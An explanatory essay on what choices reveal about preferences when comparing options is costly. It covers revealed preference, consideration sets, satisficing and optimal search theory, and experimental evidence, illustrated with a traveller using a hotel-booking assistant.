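# Inferring user preferences from choices made under search costs and satisficing

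## What does a choice reveal when comparing options is costly?

Economists infer what people want from what they choose, and recommendation software and AI assistants do much the same with clicks and purchases. The inference is easiest to defend when a person has compared every option, but people rarely do. Comparing takes time and effort, so they look at a few options, stop at one that is good enough, and often keep the defaults someone else has set. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have all studied how much such choices reveal about preferences.

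A traveller asks an assistant for a hotel in an unfamiliar city, and the assistant returns a list of 40. The traveller reads the first three entries in order, books the third and closes the list. What can an observer conclude about the other 39 hotels?

### The classical inference

The economist Paul Samuelson gave the classical answer, which economists call revealed preference, in 1938. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) summarises his view that a consumer who chooses x when y was also available reveals a preference for x over y. Samuelson was writing about shoppers with budgets, so "available" meant roughly that the shopper could have afforded the other basket of goods at the going prices. On the classical reading, the traveller who booked the third hotel prefers it to each of the other 39, provided all 40 had rooms the traveller could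 afford.

A preference here is a person's ranking of options by how much they want them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar notion, a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". A traveller who would rather sleep near the station than near the airport has a preference in this sense before booking anything. Philosophers disagree about how preference relates to choice. Hausman (2023), who holds that preferences are evaluations, calls revealed preference theory "completely untenable". A utility u(x) represents the ranking with a number that is higher the more the person wants option x. If the traveller prefers the third hotel to the second, then u(third) is larger than u(second). Only the order matters here, so utilities of 10 and 9 describe the same ranking as utilities of 10 and 2.

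Samuelson also gave economists a way to test whether someone's choices fit the theory. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, a person who has revealed a preference for x over y should not reveal a preference for y over x on another occasion. Suppose the traveller booked the Station Hotel in March, when the Park Hotel was also on the list, and booked the Park Hotel in April, when the Station Hotel was on the list at the same price. The two bookings violate the axiom. If the traveller's tastes have not changed, the only explanation under the classical theory is that the traveller is irrational.

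### The premise behind it

There is a duller explanation. In April the Station Hotel might have been entry 22, and the traveller never got that far.

The classical inference from choice to preference is valid only if the person considered every available option. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) describes this as a hidden assumption of the standard theory, and *Filtering Down to Size* (Emenuga, 2023) calls it "full consideration". *Revealed Attention* gives the example of someone who uses a search engine and looks only at the first page of results because going through them all would take too long. She picks the best item on that page, but her favourite may be on page two. If it is, an observer who assumes she considered every result will wrongly infer that she prefers the item she picked. She is following her ranking, but applying it only to the items she saw.

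A person's consideration set is the options they examined before choosing, which are often fewer than those available. The traveller's consideration set has three hotels.

People end up with small consideration sets for different reasons. Some do not know what they are missing, like a traveller who thinks the list ends at the bottom of the screen. Caplin and Dean (2011) note in *Search, choice, and revealed preference* that when search is incomplete, a person may choose an option because they are unaware of a better one. Other people know there is more to see and decide not to look. Emenuga's example is a shopper who wants a banana and inspects only the front row of the display. Masatlioglu and colleagues list similar rules, such as comparing only the three cheapest suppliers or only the most advertised products.

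Deciding not to look further can be sensible because each additional option has a search cost, which is the time, effort or money a person spends finding and evaluating it. For the traveller, this is the work of opening a fourth entry, skimming the reviews and checking the distance on a map. At three minutes an entry, the 37 unread hotels would take nearly two hours, which is a long time to spend for a slightly better room. So the traveller may have been satisficing, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's term for examining options in turn and taking the first that is good enough. If good enough meant a quiet room within walking distance of the station for under 150 euros, and the third hotel was the first to qualify, the traveller had no reason to open the fourth.

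### Which comparisons survive

Without the premise of full consideration, most of the classical conclusion no longer follows. The traveller read three entries and booked the third, so the observer can still rank the third hotel above the first two. The booking gives no information about how much the traveller would have liked any of the 37 unread hotels.

Suppose a traveller reads the first three entries in a list of 40 hotels and books the third. A complete ranking of the 40 hotels would settle 780 pairwise comparisons, but this booking settles only two, between the third hotel and each of the first two. It doesn't show which of the first two the traveller prefers, since the traveller turned both down. The booked hotel could be the traveller's favourite on the whole list, or it could rank 38th. If the traveller had compared all 40 hotels, the same booking would settle 39 comparisons.

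Those two comparisons also depend on the observer having a record of what the traveller read. An observer who sees only the booking confirmation can't settle any comparisons. Emenuga considers a person who picks y from a menu of x, y and z. Without full consideration, the observer can't say that the person prefers y to x or z, because the person may have examined neither. The observer can be sure only that the person considered y.

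The two surviving comparisons also depend on conditions, though milder ones. The first two hotels must still have been bookable when the traveller decided. If the second sold its last room while the traveller was reading about the third, the booking doesn't show which of the two they preferred. The traveller must also have been picking the best of the hotels they had read about, or at least rejecting those that fell short of their standard. Finally, the comparisons are between the hotels as the traveller understood them. Someone who looked at the price and photographs but skipped the cancellation terms has compared the hotels only on price and photographs.

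The traveller may have ignored the 37 hotels because they were unappealing, in which case the neglect is itself a sign of preference. Masatlioglu and colleagues accept that attention can be read this way, but they add that doing so requires a more concrete account of how the person came to consider some options and not others. That seems right. If the traveller had first told the assistant to hide everything above 150 euros, the assistant could infer a good deal about what they want to pay from the absence of expensive hotels in the consideration set. If the traveller simply started at the top and read down, the hotels they skipped have only their position in common. Those hotels probably are worse for this traveller if the assistant sorted the list well, but the evidence for that comes from what the assistant knew when it sorted the list, not from the booking.

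Watching the same person for longer doesn't help much either. Masatlioglu and colleagues imagine a supermarket with two aisles, where products x and y come in boxes too big to share an aisle and the store puts y in the first aisle whenever it is in stock. One customer prefers x to y but never goes beyond the first aisle. She will never buy x when y is in stock, and she will buy y when the store has only those two products. Her receipts would consistently suggest that she prefers y. Similarly, if a hotel list always places one chain above another, a traveller who reads only the first three entries could appear to prefer the higher-placed chain even if she likes the other better.

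Even when choices satisfy the weak axiom, they do not justify the classical inference from choice to preference. Masatlioglu and colleagues point out that an observer cannot tell whether such choices come from a person who surveys every option and takes the best or from one who notices only the option they take. Inconsistent choices can be more informative, because under certain assumptions about how attention works, a reversal shows which option the person must have noticed.

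The difference also matters to hotel owners. If nobody books hotel 27, travellers may be reading its entry and disliking the hotel, or they may never be reaching the entry. New mattresses might help in the first case, but not if the hotel's only problem is that it is listed 27th. Masatlioglu and colleagues argue more generally that a firm with an unpopular product needs to know which explanation is right, because the remedies differ.

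### Other traces a traveller leaves

Booking the third hotel is an act of acceptance, which means taking an offered option or approving a proposed action. Saying yes to a single hotel proposed by the assistant would also be acceptance, but it would reveal less than booking from the list, because the traveller would be comparing that hotel only with saying no and continuing to look, which has a search cost. A tired traveller at eleven at night may say yes just because they prefer booking the hotel to spending another half hour on the phone.

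Suppose that after the booking, the assistant tells the traveller by message that it will add breakfast for 15 euros a day unless they object. The traveller does not reply, so the assistant adds breakfast. The missing reply is silence, which means not responding when one could have. The added breakfast is the default, which is what happens if the person does nothing. The silence does not show that the traveller wanted breakfast, because they may have thought 15 euros too little to argue about, or may never have opened the message. When the traveller accepts a hotel, the observer at least has an act to interpret and knows that the traveller had the hotel in view at the time. With silence, the observer cannot be sure that the traveller even saw the offer.

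The assistant may also log which entries the traveller opened, how long each stayed on the screen, and which one they booked. This is implicit feedback, behaviour that a system records as evidence of preference without asking the user for a judgement. The log is more useful than the confirmation email because it contains something close to the consideration set. But it also includes 37 hotels that the traveller did not open, and software that counts these as rejections is making the classical inference without its premise, that the traveller considered every option. Viewing times can mislead too, since a page can stay on the screen while the traveller does something else.

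### What the traveller preferred, endorses and will want again

An observer might ask which hotel the traveller preferred among those they read about, whether the traveller endorses the booking, or what the traveller will want on the next trip. People treat these as one question about "what the user wants", but a single booking can support quite different answers to each.

The booking gives the strongest evidence about the narrowest question, the user's preference among the hotels they read about. If there is a record of the three entries they read, and the mild conditions above hold, we can infer that they preferred the third hotel to the first two. The remaining problem is mostly identification, meaning whether the data, under stated assumptions, fit only one ranking or several.

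Whether the traveller stands behind the result is a question about endorsement. A person endorses an option if they judge that they stand behind it and that judgement survives relevant information and reflection. Economists have tended to skip this question and, as Beshears, Choi and colleagues observe, nearly always assume that the preferences people reveal represent their true interests. Suppose the traveller learns at check-in that hotel 12 was cheaper, quieter and closer to the station. This doesn't change their preference for the third hotel over the first two, but they may well no longer stand behind the booking. Or they may say that a quieter room wasn't worth two hours of reading, in which case they endorse the way they chose while admitting that the hotel was not the best on the list.

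Whether a choice predicts later ones is a separate question from whether the traveller is happy with it or endorses it. A traveller can be happy with a cheap room near the station and want nothing like it next month, when the children are coming. Someone who always books the first tolerable hotel and always regrets it is easy to predict but endorses none of those bookings. The assistant can also help make its own prediction come true. If it notes the booking and moves similar hotels to the top of the next list, a traveller who again reads only three entries will probably book one of them, whatever is further down.

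## When does it make sense to stop searching?

The traveller booked the third of 40 hotels without reading the other 37 entries. Whether that was sensible depends on the search cost of checking another hotel and how much better the next one was likely to be. In Herbert Simon's theory of satisficing, the traveller stops at the first hotel that is good enough. In the economists' theory of optimal search, the traveller stops once the expected gain from checking another hotel is smaller than the search cost. Both theories can predict the same booking, and researchers have long argued over whether satisficing is just a form of optimal search.

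### Simon's good-enough rule

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon wanted an account of choice that people could carry out with the information and computing power they have. The classical theories required a person to value every possible outcome of every option, and often to assign it a probability as well. Simon knew of no evidence that anyone does this when a choice is at all complicated. In his simplest alternative, each outcome is either satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and the person takes the first satisfactory option. The boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory is the aspiration level, a term from psychology.

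Simon's main example is someone selling a house who regards any price over $15,000 as satisfactory. This puts offers of $16,000 and $25,000 in the same grade, even though $25,000 is better. Simon defended this by pointing out that the two offers may not arrive together. The seller may have to accept or refuse $16,000 before knowing whether anyone will offer $25,000, and for that decision the seller only needs to know whether $16,000 is acceptable. Similarly, chess players who find a forced mate play it without checking for another. Simon tried the approach on two middle-game positions, where the next sixteen moves could be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways, and found that examining fewer than 100 lines of play was enough.

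A person can also hold several standards at once and take the first option that meets them all. The traveller, for example, might have standards for price, quiet and distance from the station. The traveller then doesn't need to work out how many euros a quiet room is worth, so an observer who tries to estimate that figure from the booking may be looking for a figure the traveller never had.

Simon proposed, as what he called a vague principle, that a person's aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. A traveller who opens ten entries without finding a quiet room under 150 euros may settle for one under 170. Lowering the standard makes it likely that the search ends in a choice, while raising it reduces the number of options that qualify. People can also respond to failure by widening the search, for instance to the next district.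 Simon thought that persistent searchers would do this more and lower their standards less.

If a traveller picks the best hotel they have read about or keeps to one standard, we can infer that they like the booked hotel at least as much as the ones they read about before it. This inference can fail if their standard drops during the search. Suppose the traveller turns down a hotel worth 65 to them, reads several worse entries, and lowers their standard from 70 to 60. If they then book the next hotel, worth 62, without going back over the earlier entries, they have booked a hotel they like less than one they refused.

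### The value of one more look

Simon's rule doesn't specify how high the standard should be. Economists approached that question through the cost of searching. In *The Economics of Information*, Stigler (1961) considered a buyer who asks sellers for their prices one at a time. In his simplest example, half the sellers charge $2 and half charge $3. A buyer who visits one seller pays $2.50 on average. The expected lowest price falls to $2.25 with two visits, $2.125 with three and about $2.06 with four. Each extra visit saves half as much as the one before. If a visit takes ten cents' worth of time, the buyer should make three, because the third saves 12.5 cents and the fourth would save only about six.

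Stigler's general condition is that a buyer should search until the cost of visiting one more seller equals the expected saving. The saving is larger when prices vary more and when the buyer is spending more. It could be significant in practice. In February 1959, Chicago dealers quoted prices from $2,350 to $2,515 for an identical Chevrolet.

A buyer who fixes the number of visits in advance, though, may find a $2 seller at the first shop and then needlessly visit two more. Deciding after each visit whether to continue is better. In *Economics of Information and Job Search*, McCall (1970) analysed this kind of search for an unemployed worker who receives job offers one at a time. The worker knows the distribution of offers (how likely each level of pay is), and each offer costs the same to obtain. McCall showed that the worker's best policy is to set a single reservation value, the utility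 at or above which a searcher stops, and accept the first offer that reaches it.

To find it, suppose the traveller already has a hotel with utility r and can look at one more for a cost of c. The next hotel has utility u, which the traveller learns only by looking. If u is higher than r, the traveller switches and gains u − r. If it is lower, the traveller keeps the hotel in hand and gains nothing. The gain before costs is therefore whichever is larger, u − r or 0. The reservation value is the r at which the average gain exactly equals the cost:

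E[max(u − r, 0)] = c

Here E stands for the expected value, an average that weights each possible result by its probability. Another look is worth taking only when the hotel in hand is worth less than r, because only then does the traveller expect to gain more than the search cost.

The utilities in this equation must measure how much better one hotel is than another, not just which is better, because the equation subtracts one utility from another and compares the difference with a cost. The utilities must also be in the same units as the cost.

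The traveller needs to consider only one more look, even when ten are possible. If one look isn't worth its cost now, it won't be worth it after a disappointing look either, since the odds and the cost stay the same. Another way to derive the equation is closer to McCall's. Let v be the expected value of searching optimally, after all costs. The traveller pays c, sees a hotel worth u, and then either takes it or carries on, which is again worth v. So v = E[max(u, v)] − c, and rearranging gives the same equation with v in place of r. The reservation value is therefore also the value of continuing to search, which is why it makes sense to refuse anything below it.

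### The same traveller at two search costs

Suppose hotel utilities are uniform on 0 to 100, so that every value in the range is equally likely. The chance that the next hotel beats r is (100 − r)/100. When it does, it beats r by (100 − r)/2 on average. Multiplying the two gives the expected gain, and the equation becomes:

(100 − r)²/200 = c

If a look costs 2, then (100 − r)² is 400 and r is 80. One hotel in five is worth at least 80, so the traveller needs five looks on average. The accepted hotels are spread evenly between 80 and 100, so their mean value is 90. Subtracting the 10 that five looks cost leaves an average net value of 80, which equals the reservation value.

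If a look costs 8, r falls to 60. Two hotels in five now qualify, the average search takes 2.5 looks, and the mean accepted value is 80. After search costs of 20, the traveller is left with 60.

This traveller would refuse a hotel worth 70 at a search cost of 2 but accept it at a search cost of 8. The cost might rise within a day if they first search at a desk with a large screen and later on a phone in a taxi. Their ranking of hotels and the value of this one stay the same, so an observer would be wrong to interpret the refusal as dislike or the acceptance as a change of taste.

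The reservation value also depends on how much the options vary. In a town where every hotel is worth between 40 and 60, the average is still 50, but with a search cost of 2 the reservation value is only about 51. A traveller who would refuse a hotel worth 79 in the first town should accept one worth 52 here, because the average gain from looking further is less than the search cost.

High search costs can also prevent a search from starting. McCall used this to explain discouraged workers, who stop looking for jobs because they would gain less from searching than from staying out of work. Suppose a friend offers the traveller a sofa that is worth 65 to them. At a search cost of 2, searching for a hotel is worth 80, so they search. At a cost of 8, searching is worth only 60, so they take the sofa without opening the list, even though two-fifths of the hotels on it are worth 60 or more and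 some are worth nearly 100.

### When the options differ before anyone opens them

So far, all the hotels the traveller hasn't read about have looked the same, so she has only had to decide when to stop. Usually some options look more promising than others or take longer to check, so she also has to decide which to check first. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) gives the best order for such a search. In its model, the searcher faces a set of closed boxes, each with its own opening cost and odds for the reward inside. She knows the costs and odds in advance, pays for each box she opens, and at the end keeps only the best reward she has found.

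Weitzman's solution gives each box a reservation value, or index, calculated from the equation above with that box's own cost and odds. The searcher keeps opening the closed box with the highest index until the best reward she has found is above the index of every box still closed.

Suppose box A costs 10 to open and contains either 100 or nothing, with equal chances. Its index is the r for which half of (100 − r) equals 10, which is 80. Box B costs 5 and always contains 60, so its index is 55. A searcher who could open only one box should open B, which is worth 55 after its cost, against an average of 40 for A. If she can open both, Weitzman's rule is to start with A because its index is higher.

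If she opens A first, half the time she finds 100 and stops, with 90 left after the cost. The other half of the time she finds nothing, opens B, and ends with 45 after spending 15. Her average is 67.5. If she opens B first, she has 60 in hand, but A is still worth opening, since an even chance of gaining 40 is worth 20 and costs 10. She therefore opens both boxes every time and averages 80 minus 15, or 65. The difference of 2.5 comes from B's fee of 5, which she avoids half the time by starting with A. *Recent Developments in Pandora’s Box Problem* (2023) explains the intuition for a similar pair of boxes, which is that the searcher should first open the one that gives her more information about what to do next. Here that box is A, because its contents determine whether she needs to open B.

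Half the time, then, the searcher leaves B closed, although it has the higher average value. In this example she loses nothing by doing so, because she has found 100. But if there is also a box C that costs 5 to open and contains 120 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, its index is 70, so a searcher who has found 100 in A leaves it closed too. One time in ten she misses the 120, but stopping is not a mistake, because a one-in-ten chance of gaining 20 is worth 2 and opening C would cost her 5.

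The order in which people look at options is therefore a poor guide to how much they expect to like them. As Weitzman points out, the lower end of a box's range has no effect on its index. If A's bad outcome were 50 instead of 0, A would be much better, but its index would still be 80. A traveller who looks at an unusual guesthouse before a reliable chain hotel may expect to prefer the chain but want to check first whether the guesthouse is a bargain.

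Searching in the wrong order may not cost much. In Weitzman's example, a firm is deciding which of two research projects to try first. One costs 15 and saves either 100 or 55 with equal chances. The other costs 20, takes twice as long, and saves 240 one time in five and nothing otherwise. With interest at 10 per cent a period, the firm should start with the second, even though the first looks better on nearly any ordinary measure. Starting with the second is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with the first.

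### Is satisficing only optimising with costs counted?

A satisficer with an aspiration level of 80 and an optimal searcher with a reservation value of 80 would accept and refuse the same hotels. This is the basis for the claim that satisficing is optimising once search costs are counted. On this view, a person who stops at "good enough" has worked out that looking for something better isn't worth the trouble.

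Simon made part of this argument himself in an appendix to the 1955 paper, where he derived the best acceptance price for the house seller. On any given day, this price equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offers and choosing well from then on. The same reasoning gives v = r above. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) complained that Stigler had put the theory of search back into the "old bottle of classical utility maximization". He also conceded that in the long run, aspiration levels that adapt to experience might lead to the same choices as optimal search.

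Simon objected that setting the best acceptance price requires almost complete information about the offers likely to arrive on every later day. Using a price once it is set is easy, because the seller only has to compare each offer with it. Simon thought that real sellers start with a high price, watch what comes in and adjust, without calculating any probabilities. The equation also requires the cost of discovering another option, which people generally don't know.

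Economists who treat search as optimisation concede that searchers may not know enough to stop at the right time. Stigler admitted that a buyer in a wholly new market has no idea how much prices vary, and so no idea how much searching is rational. A traveller in an unfamiliar city is in the same position. McCall found that searchers who are too optimistic about the distribution of offers search for too long.

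Suppose the traveller in the hotel example believes that utilities run from 0 to 100, but in this city they stop at 85. With a search cost of 2 per hotel, the traveller holds out for 80. Only one hotel in 17 qualifies, so the search takes 17 looks on average and leaves the traveller with 48.5 after search costs. Someone who knew the true range would hold out for about 67 and end up with about that much. A satisficer who also starts at 80 but makes the crude adjustment of dropping to 65 after five failures would avoid most of the loss, ending up with about 62 even without going back to any earlier hotel.

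An optimiser can also adjust their standard as they search. McCall outlined a policy in which the worker uses the rules of probability to revise their estimate of the wage distribution with each offer, then uses the revised estimate to decide whether to accept. A traveller searching this way would lower their standard after a run of poor hotels. But the calculation becomes much harder, and Weitzman warned that the best strategy could be very complicated when one box holds clues about the others. This is normally the case with hotels, since three expensive entries suggest that the fourth will be expensive too.

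If working out how long to search takes effort, a thorough optimiser should first work out how much effort to spend on that, which also takes effort, and so on. *When and how to satisfice* (Hey, Permana and Rochanahastin, 2017) describes this as an infinite regress. At some point the person has to use a rule they haven't optimised.

Hey and colleagues tested a theory by the economist Charles Manski in which searchers know the lowest and highest possible payoffs but not the probabilities. For a small fee they can ask whether any option reaches a given level, and for a larger one they can learn the best payoff. They plan their search to limit their largest possible regret, meaning the shortfall from the best they could have done. With payoffs between 0 and 100 and a small fee of 2, they should first ask whether any option reaches 50, then ask about 75 if one does or 25 if none does, and continue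 halving the range for at most five rounds. Paying to learn the best payoff makes sense only if it costs less than about 13. These searchers adjust their aspiration levels with experience, much as Simon described, but they are also optimising with respect to regret, so whether to call this satisficing or optimising seems mostly a matter of words.

The results below show how much a satisficer loses by choosing the standard badly in the version with known odds, for utilities uniform on 0 to 100 and a cost of 2 per look.

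| Standard | Average looks | Mean accepted value | Value after search costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 71 |
| 60 | 2.5 | 80 | 75 |
| 70 | 3.3 | 85 | 78.3 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 75 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 |

Any standard from 60 to 90 gets the traveller at least 75 of the possible 80. A rough guess is nearly as good as the exact answer, though a standard set far too high does much worse. This fits *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of more than 60 years of research, which finds that satisficing is typically worse than optimising when people know the probabilities but can be highly effective when they don't.

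The claim that satisficers are optimising is too easy to defend if the defender can choose the search cost after seeing where the search stopped. A traveller who stops at 70 is searching optimally if each look costs 4.5, and one who stops at 90 is searching optimally if each look costs 0.5. Every standard within the range is optimal at some search cost. The claim becomes testable only when someone measures the cost separately or requires it to stay the same across searches.

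### Behaviour that would tell them apart

A single booking can't distinguish the two theories, but changes in behaviour might. Suppose an experimenter tells people the odds and the cost of each look, then raises the cost from 2 to 8. Optimal searchers should lower their standard from 80 to 60 before looking at another option. Satisficers whose standards depend on experience may hold out for 80 until some options have fallen short.

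A run of poor options also helps distinguish optimal searchers from satisficers. When people know the odds and have plenty of options left, an optimal searcher has no reason to lower their standard after five poor options in a row, but a satisficer would tend to lower theirs. The experimenter must announce the odds, and people must believe them, because someone who is still learning the odds also has good reason to lower their standard.

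The experimenter could also reduce the value of every hotel worth less than 80 to zero. The optimal standard at a search cost of 2 would still be 80, for the same reason that the bad outcome in box A doesn't affect its index. But a satisficer who found four worthless hotels for every good one would probably lower their standard.

Returning to a rejected option is weaker evidence of whether someone is satisficing. A satisficer might do it after lowering their standard, but so might an optimal searcher in Weitzman's problem. She opens the most promising boxes first, so her standard for stopping falls as she searches, and a reward that wasn't enough to stop her earlier may be the best choice later.

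Some evidence favours Simon. In *Search and Satisficing* (2011), Caplin, Dean and Martin found no sign that people lowered their standard as they searched in a laboratory task, although optimal search required them to. In *Complexity and Satisficing* (2022), Salant and Spenkuch found that a satisficing model fits experienced chess players' moves where maximisation models fail.

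## Do people stop at the first option that is good enough?

To test whether people satisfice, a researcher needs to know what each option is worth to them and what they did before choosing one. Both are hard to find out when people are choosing hotels. Caplin and colleagues instead offered students at New York University amounts of money written as arithmetic in words, like "seven plus four minus two plus one". Students prefer more money to less, so the researchers knew how they would rank the options. But a student had to do the sum to find out what an option was worth, and that effort was the search cost.

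Each set had 10, 20 or 40 options, and each sum had three or seven operations. The values averaged about $4, with many small amounts and a few large ones, and the students saw a graph beforehand of how likely different values were. Every round began with an option worth $0 already selected. In the standard version of the task, students could take as long as they liked, and the researchers paid them for their final choices in two random rounds.

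The 22 students in this version made 657 choices and missed the best option almost 38% of the time. On average they gave up $3.12 a round, or 17% of the most they could have earned. The share of misses rose from 7% with 10 simple options to 65% with 40 complex ones. An observer who assumed the students had considered every option would have to conclude that they often preferred less money to more.

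### Paying for the choice held at a random moment

A final choice doesn't show whether a student stopped early or looked at every option but made mistakes adding. Caplin and colleagues therefore ran another version with 76 students that recorded how each choice developed. Students could change their selection at any time during a round of up to two minutes. The computer picked a moment at random, and each student's pay depended on the option they had selected then. Students learned which moment it was only after the round.

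Suppose a student has selected an option worth $8 and then works out that another is worth $11. If she waits until the end to switch, the computer may pick an earlier moment and she will get only $8. She loses nothing by switching at once, so she does best if she always has the best option she knows of selected. In a survey afterwards, 58 of the 76 students said directly that they had always done this.

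Caplin and colleagues call the resulting record of provisional choices "choice process data". It shows which option a student thought best at each moment, but not every option she examined. If she works out a sum and finds it is worth less than her current selection, she has no reason to click on it.

### Do students switch upwards and stop at a fixed value?

A satisficer who evaluates options one at a time and keeps the best so far should switch only to options worth more than her current selection. She should keep searching while her selection is worth less than her standard, and stop once it is worth more.

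The students mostly switched from worse options to better ones. For nearly 70% of them, more than nine in ten switches fitted this pattern, and 68 of the 76 were more consistent than 95% of simulated students who switched at random. Students often missed the best option, and were much more likely to miss it in larger sets, but set size hardly affected how consistently they switched to better options.

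To test the stopping rule, the researchers assumed that all students facing the same kind of set shared one reservation value, with random variation from decision to decision. They estimated the value that best separated the selections where students stopped from those where they kept searching. The reservation values below come from the version with provisional choices.

| Options | Operations per sum | Missed best, standard task | Missed best, provisional choices | Reservation value |
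|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% | 11% | $9.54 |
| 20 | 3 | 22% | 26% | $11.18 |
| 40 | 3 | 29% | 38% | $15.54 |
| 10 | 7 | 24% | 47% | $6.36 |
| 20 | 7 | 56% | 59% | $9.95 |
| 40 | 7 | 65% | 81% | $10.84 |

With these values, the rule accounts for about 86% of decisions to stop or continue with simple sums and 78% with complex ones. Students who stopped at random would have matched it half the time. This is good evidence for satisficing, but the fit varied a lot between students, and a few hardly followed the rule. The method can also underestimate a student's standard. A student who holds $12, works out six more sums, finds nothing better and then submits looks the same as one who stopped as soon as she found the $12.

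### Why would a longer list raise the standard?

Optimal search theory correctly predicts that students will have lower standards for complex sums, which take more effort. But it also predicts that the number of options will make no difference, because checking one more option takes the same effort and is equally likely to turn up something better whether 9 options remain or 39.

With simple sums, though, the estimated value at which students stopped searching rose from $9.54 in sets of 10 to $15.54 in sets of 40. A student who found an option worth $12 would tend to stop in the small set but keep searching in the large one.

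A different search cost could explain each result, but the costs would have to differ implausibly. In the standard task, the estimates for simple sums were $10.05 with 10 options and $16.38 with 40. Given the odds the students saw, $10.05 is optimal if working out a sum costs about 32 cents' worth of effort, and $16.38 is optimal if it costs about 6 cents' worth. It is hard to see why the same kind of sum would take five times as much effort in a shorter list.

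Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students may have brought a rule of thumb from everyday life, where people often don't know what is on offer and learn more by searching longer. The students may instead have aimed for close to the best amount a set was likely to contain. Given the announced odds, the best of 10 options is worth about $12 on average and the best of 40 about $17, so the estimated standards were roughly $2 below these averages.

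The students also did not lower their standards during a round, although optimal search required it in the version with provisional choices. Late in a round, the moment selected by the computer has probably already passed, so finding a better option is less likely to affect the student's pay. If there is an even chance that the moment has passed, an improvement of $4 is worth only $2 on average, but working out the next sum takes as much effort as before.

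Caplin and colleagues tested for this decline in standards by comparing the options at which a student stopped with those after which she kept searching. If her standard was fixed, the options she stopped at should always be worth more, but if it fell, this has to be true only when she stopped earlier in one round than she kept searching in another. The students' choices contradicted 24% of the comparisons that should hold under a fixed standard and 32% of those that should hold under a falling one, so allowing for a decline didn't help to explain their behaviour.

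The students responded to the payment rule to some extent. Their estimated standards were lower with provisional choices than in the standard task for four of the six kinds of set. They also missed the best option more often, though the two-minute limit partly explains this. They may have chosen a standard to suit the task as a whole and not adjusted it as time passed.

### Time limits and bad arithmetic

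Students who gave themselves a fixed amount of time would also miss good options, but they would stop at about the same time whatever they had found. In the experiment, students whose first selection was valuable stopped quickly, and those who switched most often took much longer.

Arithmetic errors don't explain the results either. Caplin and colleagues estimated how large the errors would have to be if students had looked at every option and misjudged some of them. With 40 simple sums, the errors would need a standard deviation of about $3.50, when the average option was worth only $4. Even with errors on this scale, simulated students missed the best of 40 complex options only 44% of the time, compared with 81% for the real students, and they switched to worse options more often.

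About half the students searched roughly from top to bottom, and they were less likely to find the best option when it was further down the screen. When the sums were complex, they also seem to have skipped some options. In about 42% of these cases, they chose an option worth less than one higher up, which they should already have worked out if they were checking every option in order. A traveller who books the tenth hotel on a list may also have read only some of the nine above it.

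### Choosing products and deciding whether to search

In *A Satisficing Choice Model*, Stüttgen, Boatwright and Monroe (2012) studied choices between products with several features, recording both what people looked at and what they chose. In their model, a product is satisfactory only if every feature is acceptable. The results strongly supported a satisficing stopping rule, and the model predicted further choices better than a standard model in which people weigh up all the options.

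But people don't always stop looking when they find something satisfactory. *A simple satisficing model* (Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus, 2022) notes that some participants in that experiment kept searching, perhaps to confirm that they had chosen well. A further look therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the previous option wasn't good enough. The paper also describes an earlier analysis of survey choices that tried 944 possible satisficing rules and found that only a minority of people followed one. But the survey hadn't recorded the order in which people considered the options, so the researchers had to assume that respondents read from left to right.

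Hey and colleagues found that people were better at setting a standard than at deciding when to use one. They tested Manski's theory of limiting regret by giving 48 people 100 problems each. In each problem, participants could take the lowest payoff for free, pay to ask about a payoff level, or pay to get the highest payoff. Only 56% of the 4,800 decisions matched the theory. People took the free payoff without asking anything about half the time, though the theory recommended this in 17.5% of problems.

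When participants did ask, they usually named a level near the midpoint of the range still open, as the theory recommends. Their reluctance to ask wasn't necessarily a mistake, since on average they earned more than they would have by following the theory. They may have cared more about average income than about their largest possible regret.

### People who stop before finding anything good enough

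Laboratory participants often stop searching too early to maximise their expected payoff. *Sequential Search with Recall* summarises earlier experiments in which people used thresholds but typically set them below the optimal level. Low thresholds fit satisficing with a modest standard, but they could also be optimal for people who find the task tedious, if the experimenter counts only the fee for each look as a search cost.

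Other results fit optimal search better. Marcu and Noussair (2022), in *Sequential Search with a Price Freeze Option*, varied whether people could freeze a price while they looked elsewhere, how much freezing cost and how long they could search. People's behaviour changed in line with optimal search. The two sets of results needn't conflict, because someone can respond correctly to a change in costs and still stop too early both before and after it.

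Satisficing is harder to reconcile with people who start searching and then give up without finding anything better. de Lara and Dean (2025), in *Rational Choice Overload*, gave 621 people online a default worth 6 points and between 1 and 20 alternatives, again written as sums. Participants could keep the default or press a button to reveal the alternatives one at a time, in an order the researchers controlled. In the main version, the values in each set came from either a good distribution or a bad one, and participants didn't know which.

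When at least one alternative was better than the default, participants kept the default 9% of the time in sets with one alternative and 38% to 44% of the time in sets with 10 or more. They refused to search at all in only 5% to 7% of the larger sets. In most of the other cases where they kept the default, they had started looking but stopped before they reached anything better.

A satisficer with a fixed standard wouldn't do this. If 6 points were good enough, she would have no reason to start searching, and if they weren't, she would continue until she found something better or reached the end. The participants were more likely to stop the longer they had searched, after seeing values that suggested a bad set, and if they had found something better than the default, so they hadn't decided in advance how many options to reveal. An assistant that sees a user look at four alternatives and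 return to the default can't assume that the default met the user's standard. The user may have concluded from those four that the rest weren't worth reading.

When de Lara and Dean told another group the exact odds, poor options had much less effect on when people stopped. This may help explain why standards held steady in the student experiment, where the students had also seen the odds. Casner (2020), in *Learning while shopping*, likewise found that standards fell when people had to learn the odds as they searched. But knowing the odds doesn't always keep standards fixed. De Lara and Dean point to an experiment by Brown, Flinn and Schotter (2011), in which people who had nothing to learn about the odds still lowered their standards during each search and raised them again for the next.

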